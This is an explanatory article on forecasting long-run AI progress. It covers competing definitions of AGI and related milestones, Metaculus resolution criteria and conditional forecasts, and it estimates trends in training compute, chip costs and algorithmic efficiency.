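# Forecasting long-run AI progress and the arrival of transformative capabilities

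## What a long-run AI forecast is and what it is built from

A long-run AI forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach capabilities that would change the economy and society on a large scale, and when people will use those capabilities widely. Forecasters work from historical records of computing power, spending and test scores, from mathematical models of growth, and from expert judgement. The most common terms for such AI are artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, and transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

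The forecasts come from a small and mixed group. Epoch AI and METR, two research organizations, track measurable trends; the AI Futures Project builds models and scenarios; academics survey AI researchers; and the heads of AI companies make their own predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, lists government officials, investors and the leaders of AI laboratories as readers of these forecasts. Different readers need different dates. A safety regulator needs to know when a dangerous capability will first appear, because it can do harm before many people have it, whereas a labor ministry needs to know when jobs and wages will begin to change. Lead time matters to both. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined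 AGI and how long they thought they had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may be unprepared. A forecast lets an official say how likely transformative capabilities are to arrive early, though it doesn't remove the dilemma. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for plausible contingencies without first agreeing on their probability.

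### How developers make a model, and what a forecaster can count

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the network, partly with further examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward without a human judge.

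Using the finished model is called inference. Reasoning systems produce a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per question but gives better results on hard ones. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or a memory store, creating AI agents that can pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. Because progress has several sources, a forecaster who tracked only model size would have missed much of the recent improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains since January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference, and less from larger models alone.

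Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the Safety Report. If 100,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 29 days to reach that total.

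Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's score with a tenth of the FLOP, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI systems. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3 answered about 44 percent of them correctly in 2020, and by 2024 several models exceeded 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts reach. Scores that high leave almost no room to measure further improvement, which is a recurring problem for anyone who wants a data series that spans decades.

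### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, the period in which it doubles, sums up the pace in one number. To find how long it needs to grow by some factor F, count the doublings:

years to grow by a factor F = doubling time × log2 F

Here log2 F is the number of doublings that make up F; for example, log2 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, or one every six months. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, so it takes about five years at that rate. At sixfold growth, the doubling time falls to about 4.6 months, and the same increase takes a little under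 four years. The published range for a single well-measured trend can therefore move a forecast date by more than a year.

Exponential growth is almost unreadable on an ordinary chart. If a quantity grows fourfold each year for ten years, its last value is about a million times its first, three quarters of the total rise falls in the final year, and the early values lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

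In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of successful trend extrapolation. In January 2020 there were few cases and fewer deaths, and nothing felt like an emergency. But the numbers were growing alarmingly fast, and some people extrapolated that growth to full hospitals. The method's weakness is that a trend can be extended on paper whether or not the chips, money and electricity exist to sustain it.

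### A probability distribution over dates

A proper forecast is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by each date. No method yields a single year that anyone should trust. Most published figures are points on this distribution. The forecaster gives the event a 10 percent chance of happening by the 10th percentile date, a 50 percent chance by the median, and a 90 percent chance by the 90th percentile. The 10th percentile is often more useful than the median to someone who must be ready in time.

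Barnett (2020) posed a question of this kind, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. At some point between July and October 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 users gave a 25% chance that such a system would be devised before late March 2028, a 50% chance before 8 November 2030, and a 75% chance before October 2036. The forecast is skewed towards later dates, with the 50% date less than three years after the 25% date and the 75% date about six years after that. Most forecasts of this sort have that shape because the event cannot happen before the forecast is made but could happen almost arbitrarily late.

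The most likely single year therefore usually falls before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario of rapid progress, clarifying that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecast can also give some probability to "never". In February 2025 the Metaculus forecasters placed 1.7 percent of their probability after 25 December 2199, which covers both later arrival and no arrival at all. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast leaves much more probability for late or no arrival. He gave over 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers both later dates and "never", and his 90th percentile must lie beyond this century. He thinks some such AI is close to inevitable if society and computing keep advancing, so presumably most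 of that third means "late". A forecaster who gave "never" more than 10 percent would have no 90th percentile. An average date is undefined if "never" has any probability above zero, which is a good reason to quote medians.

The spread of one person's distribution measures that person's uncertainty, while the spread of medians across a group measures disagreement. The members of a group can therefore give similar medians even when each is very unsure. Forecasts also depend on assumptions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's November dates assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a treaty that halted development would not prove those dates wrong.

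### Four ways to arrive at a date

The most direct method is to extrapolate a measured trend. METR records the length of software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's time, that AI agents complete with 50 percent success. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues note that agents would complete week-long projects by the late 2020s at the long-run pace, or by late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster recent pace. This method uses real data and few assumptions, but it does assume that nothing breaks the trend and that the measured quantity has a known relation to the event being forecast. AI has not advanced at a regular pace from passing a fourth-grade science exam to passing a fifth-grade one and so on up to Nobel-level work, a progression Karnofsky says would be "polite". Chess programs, for example, beat the best humans long before any program could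 reliably tell a dog from a cat.

A forecaster can instead estimate what a capability requires and when that requirement will be met. Karnofsky compares this to watching a pan of water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. There are no bubbles yet, and so no trend in bubbles to extend, but someone who knows that water boils at 212 degrees can say something about when they will appear. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report applied this method to AI, using estimates of the human brain's computing power as the requirement. However, nobody has measured what AI actually requires. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological assumptions can shift the forecast date by decades.

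A forecast can also model the process that produces progress. Such a model represents the inputs to AI research, chiefly compute and the work of researchers, and calculates how fast they yield better systems. Unlike a straight line on a logarithmic chart, it can include feedback: once AI does part of the research, progress speeds up, and the next systems do a larger part. But its parameters are hard to observe. In the model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023, the answer depends largely on how fast AI can take over research tasks, which is highly uncertain.

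The remaining method is eliciting judgement, which means asking people for probabilities. Surveys collect these from AI researchers, and platforms such as Metaculus collect them from anyone willing to build up a forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions about world events). People can weigh evidence that no data series captures. But no one has a track record on the arrival of AGI, and small changes in a question's wording can move the answers by decades.

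The four methods depend on one another. Cotra needed a trend in compute to estimate when anyone could afford enough to match a brain, modellers use judgement to set parameters they can't observe, and panel members read the trend charts and the models. When several methods give the same date, it is partly because they share inputs.

### AI in December 2026 and the movement of the dates

Descriptions of AI from only a year ago are already badly out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, listed projects lasting several days among the tasks AI could not complete on its own. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, scores had risen from about 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro by early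 2026. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration coming from AI itself. AI performance is still uneven across different kinds of tasks.

Forecast dates have also moved, mostly closer but unevenly. The Metaculus median for general AI was about 2070 in 2020 and April 2030 by February 2025. It then moved later, to October 2033 on Barnett's question in October 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives 2033 for February 2026. A later reading was November 2030. The median for the site's easier question, on "weakly general" AI, has moved later since 2023, when The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported it as January 2026. The 2026 median is September 2027. Among AI researchers, the median for machines that do every task better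 and more cheaply than people went from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in one a year later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Forecast dates drift later through waiting alone, because each year without the event removes some of the early probability. A move to earlier dates means that progress was faster than the forecasters expected. Todd (2026) found this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly.

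A forecaster first chooses an event to predict and measures compute, spending, efficiency and capability over time. The forecaster then uses these measurements to estimate a date, by working out what the event requires, extrapolating trends, and modeling how AI speeds up its own development. After weighing that date against surveys, panels and company statements, the forecaster combines and scores the results, and estimates how long the capability will take to go from first demonstration to general use.

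## Choosing the event whose date is forecast

Two people can agree on every fact about AI progress and still give dates decades apart because they are forecasting different events. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier than the median date for every occupation becoming fully automatable. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that even someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median time to arrival by changing the definition.

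Forecasters who define the event in the same way can still disagree widely about whether it will happen by a given date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same definition as the judges it addresses, who put the probability between about 10 and 45 percent, at least ten times the paper's estimate.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists typically forecast capability, and economists typically forecast transformation. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and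 an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The boundaries between these stages are unclear. A company may have a system for months before telling anyone, and it may not know what the system can do, because laboratory tests are poor at establishing broad, real-world abilities. Some important dates don't match any of the stages. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people count down to when they talk about timelines. One is a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could come before wide deployment. Some policymakers prefer to define the event by an input such as training compute, which is easier to check. But the same amount of compute can produce systems of very different ability, and a developer can stay just below the threshold.

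### What each milestone requires

AGI has several definitions in current use. Sarma and colleagues use the economic definition from OpenAI's charter and also describe one based on autonomy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a cognitive definition and mentions a profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. The judges in the 2043 debate used a cost-based definition. The AI Futures Project defined the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

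| Milestone | Stage | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, economic | Capability | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| AGI, cognitive | Capability | AI matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency |
| AGI, autonomous | Capability | AI forms and pursues complex goals in diverse fields without people specifying the methods |
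| AGI, cost-based | Capability | People can quickly and affordably train AI for nearly all tasks of economic or strategic value, at about human cost or less |
| AGI, profit-based | Deployment | AI generates $100 billion in profits |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Capability | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Capability, though some readers place it in deployment | Every occupation is fully automatable |
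| Automated Coder | Capability | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| SAR | Capability | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| TED-AI | Capability | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
| Transformative AI | Transformation | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

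The same AI systems can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the claim that AGI has already arrived because current systems do better than average on many tasks. Definitions based on task performance can support this claim if someone chooses favorable tasks. Under economic definitions, the claim remains unsettled without evidence that AI is replacing labor broadly. Definitions based on human cognitive tests or on learning new skills don't support it, although the evidence on new skills consists of 2025 scores that newer models have far exceeded.

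A numerical score doesn't remove the vagueness. *A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten domains and scores GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. If the domains count equally, a system with full marks in nine and no long-term memory scores 90 percent, yet it couldn't remember what a colleague told it the day before. The paper recommends reporting the score for each domain alongside the total. The profit threshold has a different flaw, since a company could pass it with a popular narrow product or miss it because competitors offered equally capable AI for free.

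The milestones differ most in whether they include physical work. The cognitive definition of AGI excludes it, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that can also do physical tasks. TED-AI excludes it too, but HLMI includes it because it covers "every task". An AI that could do all office work but couldn't repair a burst pipe might be a TED-AI without being HLMI. So the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 doesn't directly contradict a researcher's forecast of HLMI in 2047. "Most economically valuable work" could be read as including or excluding physical work.

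HLMI has also had two meanings. An older survey wording required that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than the newer wording, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It is unclear whether an AI that chooses the right drug every time is working "unaided" if the law requires a doctor's signature. For FAOL, the signature shouldn't matter, because an occupation can be automatable even when the law reserves it for people. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so anyone who quotes its date should say whether they mean it to include deployment.

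An AI system might be able to do many jobs but need too much computing capacity to replace many workers. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a TED-AI could automate 95 percent of US remote jobs if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10 percent of them with half the country's AI computing capacity. A system that only just met this condition would need about five times the national capacity to do them all. The required level of reliability is less clear. Suppose an AI gives better legal advice than a leading lawyer in 98 cases out of 100 and invents a statute in the other two. Whether it equals the lawyer depends on whether one compares their average performance or their worst mistakes.

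The Automated Coder and SAR definitions compare AI working alone with people working without AI. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the people at these companies already use AI. Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research is stricter. It requires that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. Suppose the best human researchers would advance at speed 1 without AI, the AI alone at speed 2, and both together at speed 8. The AI is then a SAR, but firing the people would cut the pace by 75 percent. Cotra also names a much earlier milestone, "adequacy", when machines could make any progress with no people. No company is likely to run these experiments, so somebody will have to estimate the results.

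A SAR also doesn't guarantee a TED-AI soon afterwards. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of faster AI research is evidence for a SAR but has no bearing on the step from a SAR to a TED-AI. People who expect a long gap think that AI will still need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. The AI Futures Project models the step as a continuation of the same progress. The two milestones therefore need separate forecasts.

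Names also change meaning over time. The AI Futures Project used to require a SAR to match a company's best researchers even if those researchers were 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous, but now requires it only to match them as they are. "Superintelligence" is used even less consistently. Tadepalli uses it for TED-AI and Mowshowitz extends it to a SAR, but the AI Futures Project reserves it for AI that is twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional.

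Transformative AI is hard to date because the term can refer to a system or to its effect on the economy. Forecasters often define it as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, for example from 3 percent a year, at which the world economy doubles in about 23 years, to 30 percent, at which it doubles in under three. Such growth would be easy to recognize once it had happened, but the system responsible might have existed for years beforehand. Cotra's biological anchors report used the term "transformative AI", but it estimated when someone could afford to train such a system, which is a forecast of capability rather than growth.

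### Resolution criteria and the two Metaculus questions

A forecasting site needs a way to decide whether an event has happened, so the author of a question writes resolution criteria, the conditions that settle it. For Metaculus's "weakly general" AI, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions for a single system:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.
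- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with "less than ten SAT exams" in its training data.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.
- It scores at least 90 percent on sentences in which the reader must work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

Barnett's question on "general" AI has stricter requirements. According to a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test" with text, images and audio, and use a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must also reach "at least 90% mean accuracy" on the exam questions of Massive Multitask Language Understanding and score highly on a set of programming problems.

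AI can already do much of this. Leading models have scored above 90 percent on the exam questions, and they can handle much harder tasks than school mathematics and interpreting ambiguous sentences. But a system can have an ability without meeting the condition that is supposed to test it. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and seldom disclose what it contains, so few could show that their model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. They also train chatbots to admit to being AI, so a judge can easily identify one. And a company has little commercial reason to have its best model play a 1984 Atari game or build a toy car.

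The opposite failure is also possible, because a developer could prepare one system for the listed tests even if it couldn't learn an unfamiliar job. The Ferrari test requires only one successful demonstration, which is little evidence of reliability. In April 2026, the price on a thinly traded Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, implied a 76 percent chance that Barnett's question would resolve on a system that the market's author wouldn't call AGI. Sarma and colleagues expect concrete criteria to produce earlier forecast dates than surveys do, because narrow targets are easier to reach. Conditions like the SAT one make the dates later instead.

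The median forecasts are hard to reconcile. In autumn 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033. They also expected the first superintelligent AI about 33 months after weakly general AI, which would be mid-2030, three years before general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for general AI. Still, the most likely explanation is that people were forecasting the particular tests in each question, and a superintelligent AI might arrive before any AI has assembled the model Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

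### Forecasts that hold only under a condition

An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an event, while a conditional forecast gives that probability assuming something else is true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a win would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

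In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made clear that they were forecasting only a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Under that condition, their medians for an Automated Coder were January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. None of these is a prediction of when an Automated Coder will actually arrive. To get one, a forecaster also needs the probability that the condition holds, and a forecast for the world where it doesn't:

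P(by date) = P(condition) × P(by date, if it holds) + P(no condition) × P(by date, if it fails)

Halstead's median means that an Automated Coder has a 50 percent chance of arriving by January 2029, given full speed. Suppose, for illustration, that full speed has a 60 percent chance, and that without it an Automated Coder has a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 percent. Because this is below 50 percent, the unconditional median is later than January 2029.

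Conditional forecasts are still useful, particularly to someone who can change the condition. A government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen with and without one, and a single date that combines both cases doesn't show the difference. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

Conditional forecasts are hard to grade. If the condition fails, the forecast is void, so a grader must first decide whether the condition held. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" would probably never hold, since every company spends some time on safety tests or on products that don't advance its research. The AI Futures Project's November condition, no "substantial deliberate slowdown", is easier to satisfy, but it's unclear how long a pause must last to be substantial. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*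 from 2025 was more specific, excluding large catastrophes, government or self-imposed slowdowns, and significant supply chain disruptions.

### "AGI by 2030" as three gradable statements

"AGI by 2030" leaves open what AGI is, who decides, and whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030. One could replace it with three statements, one for each stage:

1. By 31 December 2030, an independent evaluator reports that one AI system, without human help, has matched or beaten experienced professionals on at least 90 percent of 500 remote-work tasks chosen in advance, at no more than the professionals' cost.
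2. In an official US business survey covering December 2030, at least half of firms with more than 250 employees say that AI carries out an entire job function with no employee checking individual results.
3. US output per hour worked grows by an average of at least 5 percent a year over 2029 and 2030, according to the first official annual figures.

Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's odds for TED-AI before 2028 should give the capability statement a higher probability, provided that an evaluator runs the test and nobody slows development. The capability statement allows three more years and only requires the AI to match experienced professionals. The deployment statement also depends on managers, insurers and regulators, who could hold back a system that has passed the test. US productivity has historically grown by about 2 percent a year, so 5 percent would be a striking break.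 Nobody has to interpret the productivity figure, but growth that fast could have causes other than AI.

A forecaster could give these statements probabilities of 75, 35 and 10 percent without contradicting themselves. Two people might agree on all three numbers even though one calls AGI by 2030 likely and the other calls it absurd.

Before estimating a date, it is worth checking that the target answers these questions:

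- Is the date that of first existence, public announcement, wide use or measurable effect?
- Which tasks count, and do they include physical work?
- Whom must the AI match, how reliably, and at what cost?
- How much may people help it or check its work?
- Who will decide, on what published evidence, and by what day?
- Could a system pass without the ability that matters, or have that ability and never pass?
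- What does the forecast assume about the world, and how would anyone know if the assumption had failed?

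## Measuring the growth of computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency

Once a forecaster has chosen an event, the first data to collect usually concern inputs: how much calculation developers can put into a model, what it costs, and how well they use it. Effective compute combines these. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, and training compute itself has several parts:

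effective compute = spending rate × FLOP per dollar × length of the training run × algorithmic efficiency

The spending rate is what a developer pays per day for the chips working on the run. Published figures often use other definitions, which makes double counting easy. For example, the total cost of a run already includes its length, so multiplying it by length again would count length twice. Much of a company's whole compute budget goes to experiments and serving customers, so a forecaster who starts from that budget also needs to multiply by the share that goes to the run.

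Growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply to give growth in effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's 2020 forecast, puts growth at 3.6-fold a year for compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms, or about 10.8-fold combined. Over four years, compute grows 168-fold and efficiency 81-fold, so effective compute grows about 13,600-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, puts compute growth at fivefold a year. With the same algorithmic growth, that rate would raise the four-year total to about 50,600-fold, nearly four times as much.

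### Compute and spending when companies disclose little

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, anyone can estimate its training compute. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Leading companies have mostly stopped publishing these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

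The fivefold figure covers the largest language-model runs since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The interval is less reliable for recent growth because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

Electric power is often the best evidence of a company's total compute. OpenAI reported data center capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used chip specifications, and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, to convert these into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit). Power tripled each year while compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. These estimates are consistent with the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly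 paid for cloud computing in 2025. If it had 900,000 H100-equivalents on average that year, it paid about $2 per chip-hour, which is a plausible price.

Google DeepMind's computing power is harder to estimate because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

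The big cloud companies publish their capital spending, but it is a poor proxy for the spending rate in the identity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put it at nearly $700 billion for 2026, part of which goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their spending is growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold for OpenAI.

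FLOP per dollar has improved by about 49 percent a year since 2023, which Epoch AI calculates from what buyers spent on each kind of chip in each quarter. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a forecaster who used only a year of data could have found a rate far above or below the average. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers a longer period and finds that the chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and their release price every 5.03 years, so performance per dollar rose by about 41 percent a year. Memory bandwidth doubled only every three years or more, so a chip may spend more time waiting for data and fall further short of its advertised speed.

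The price of renting an AI chip can move differently from the price of buying one. Hourly rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 because supply was tight, so a developer that rents could have been getting fewer FLOP per dollar even as chips improved.

The length of training runs has also been growing, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that runs will last a year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than a year make little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first.

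These rates roughly agree. The cost of a leading training run has grown 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar has grown 1.49-fold, which implies that compute has grown 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year, so spending per day of training has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

### Finding the compute that matches an old result

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by finding the least compute that newer methods need to match an old result, because efficiency does not appear in bills or hardware specifications. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, by training later models only until each one matched its accuracy. The most efficient 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

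Later estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency are higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every nine months in image classification (about a 2.5-fold gain a year), and another that it halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 (about 2.7-fold a year). The "threefold" that many forecasts use comes from the language-model estimate.

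Measured algorithmic progress tends to be slower on easy tasks because researchers have already found most of the savings. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that matching AlexNet had become easy compared with advancing the frontier, and that this difference in difficulty can change the measured rate by a factor of ten. Cotra's 2020 forecast underestimated algorithmic progress largely because it relied mainly on the AlexNet result.

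*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grouped language models by their score on a combined index and tracked the least compute that had reached each score. That minimum fell about 9-fold a year at a score of 20, 26-fold at 35, 30,000-fold at 45 and 2-fold at 50. Progress was not consistently faster at higher scores, and the 30,000-fold figure mostly reflects how few models there are at each level. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold. One critic attributed the high numbers to two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. He withdrew that claim because removing them cut the average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged, though he still thought the method unreliable.

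Algorithmic efficiency also probably improves more slowly for developers advancing the frontier than for those catching up. A company that wants to match an existing model can train a small model on the large one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but somebody had to train the original first. The catch-up rate is therefore the one to use in forecasting when a dangerous capability will become cheap, but forecasting when it will first exist requires the frontier rate.

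Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a frontier rate from a single capability score that joins many benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same methods. They then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that is about 6-fold.

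The weak point in this estimate is k, which comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. A modest error in k changes the answer a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the separate effects of compute, release period and developer on the scores of 809 models. Progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year. Some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others from the same company, so a trend based on a handful of models can easily be misleading.

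Their best-known finding is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This share may be too high. In their data, frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, whereas fivefold annual growth would give 25-fold. They start from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although OpenAI had released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the language-model estimate and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviews this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He also accepts a serious criticism of his earlier work, that it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.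 Algorithmic efficiency is by far the least certain factor in the identity. With compute growing fivefold a year, Ho's interval means that effective compute is growing between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

### Dependence on scale and on data

The identity treats efficiency as separate from compute, but some improvements work better the more compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain at small scale, while the language-model study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

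Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer. In experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and amount of data multiplies this by 3.7, and smaller changes multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. But nobody has checked whether the trend holds from the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP, up to the 2023 budgets of around 10^22 FLOP.

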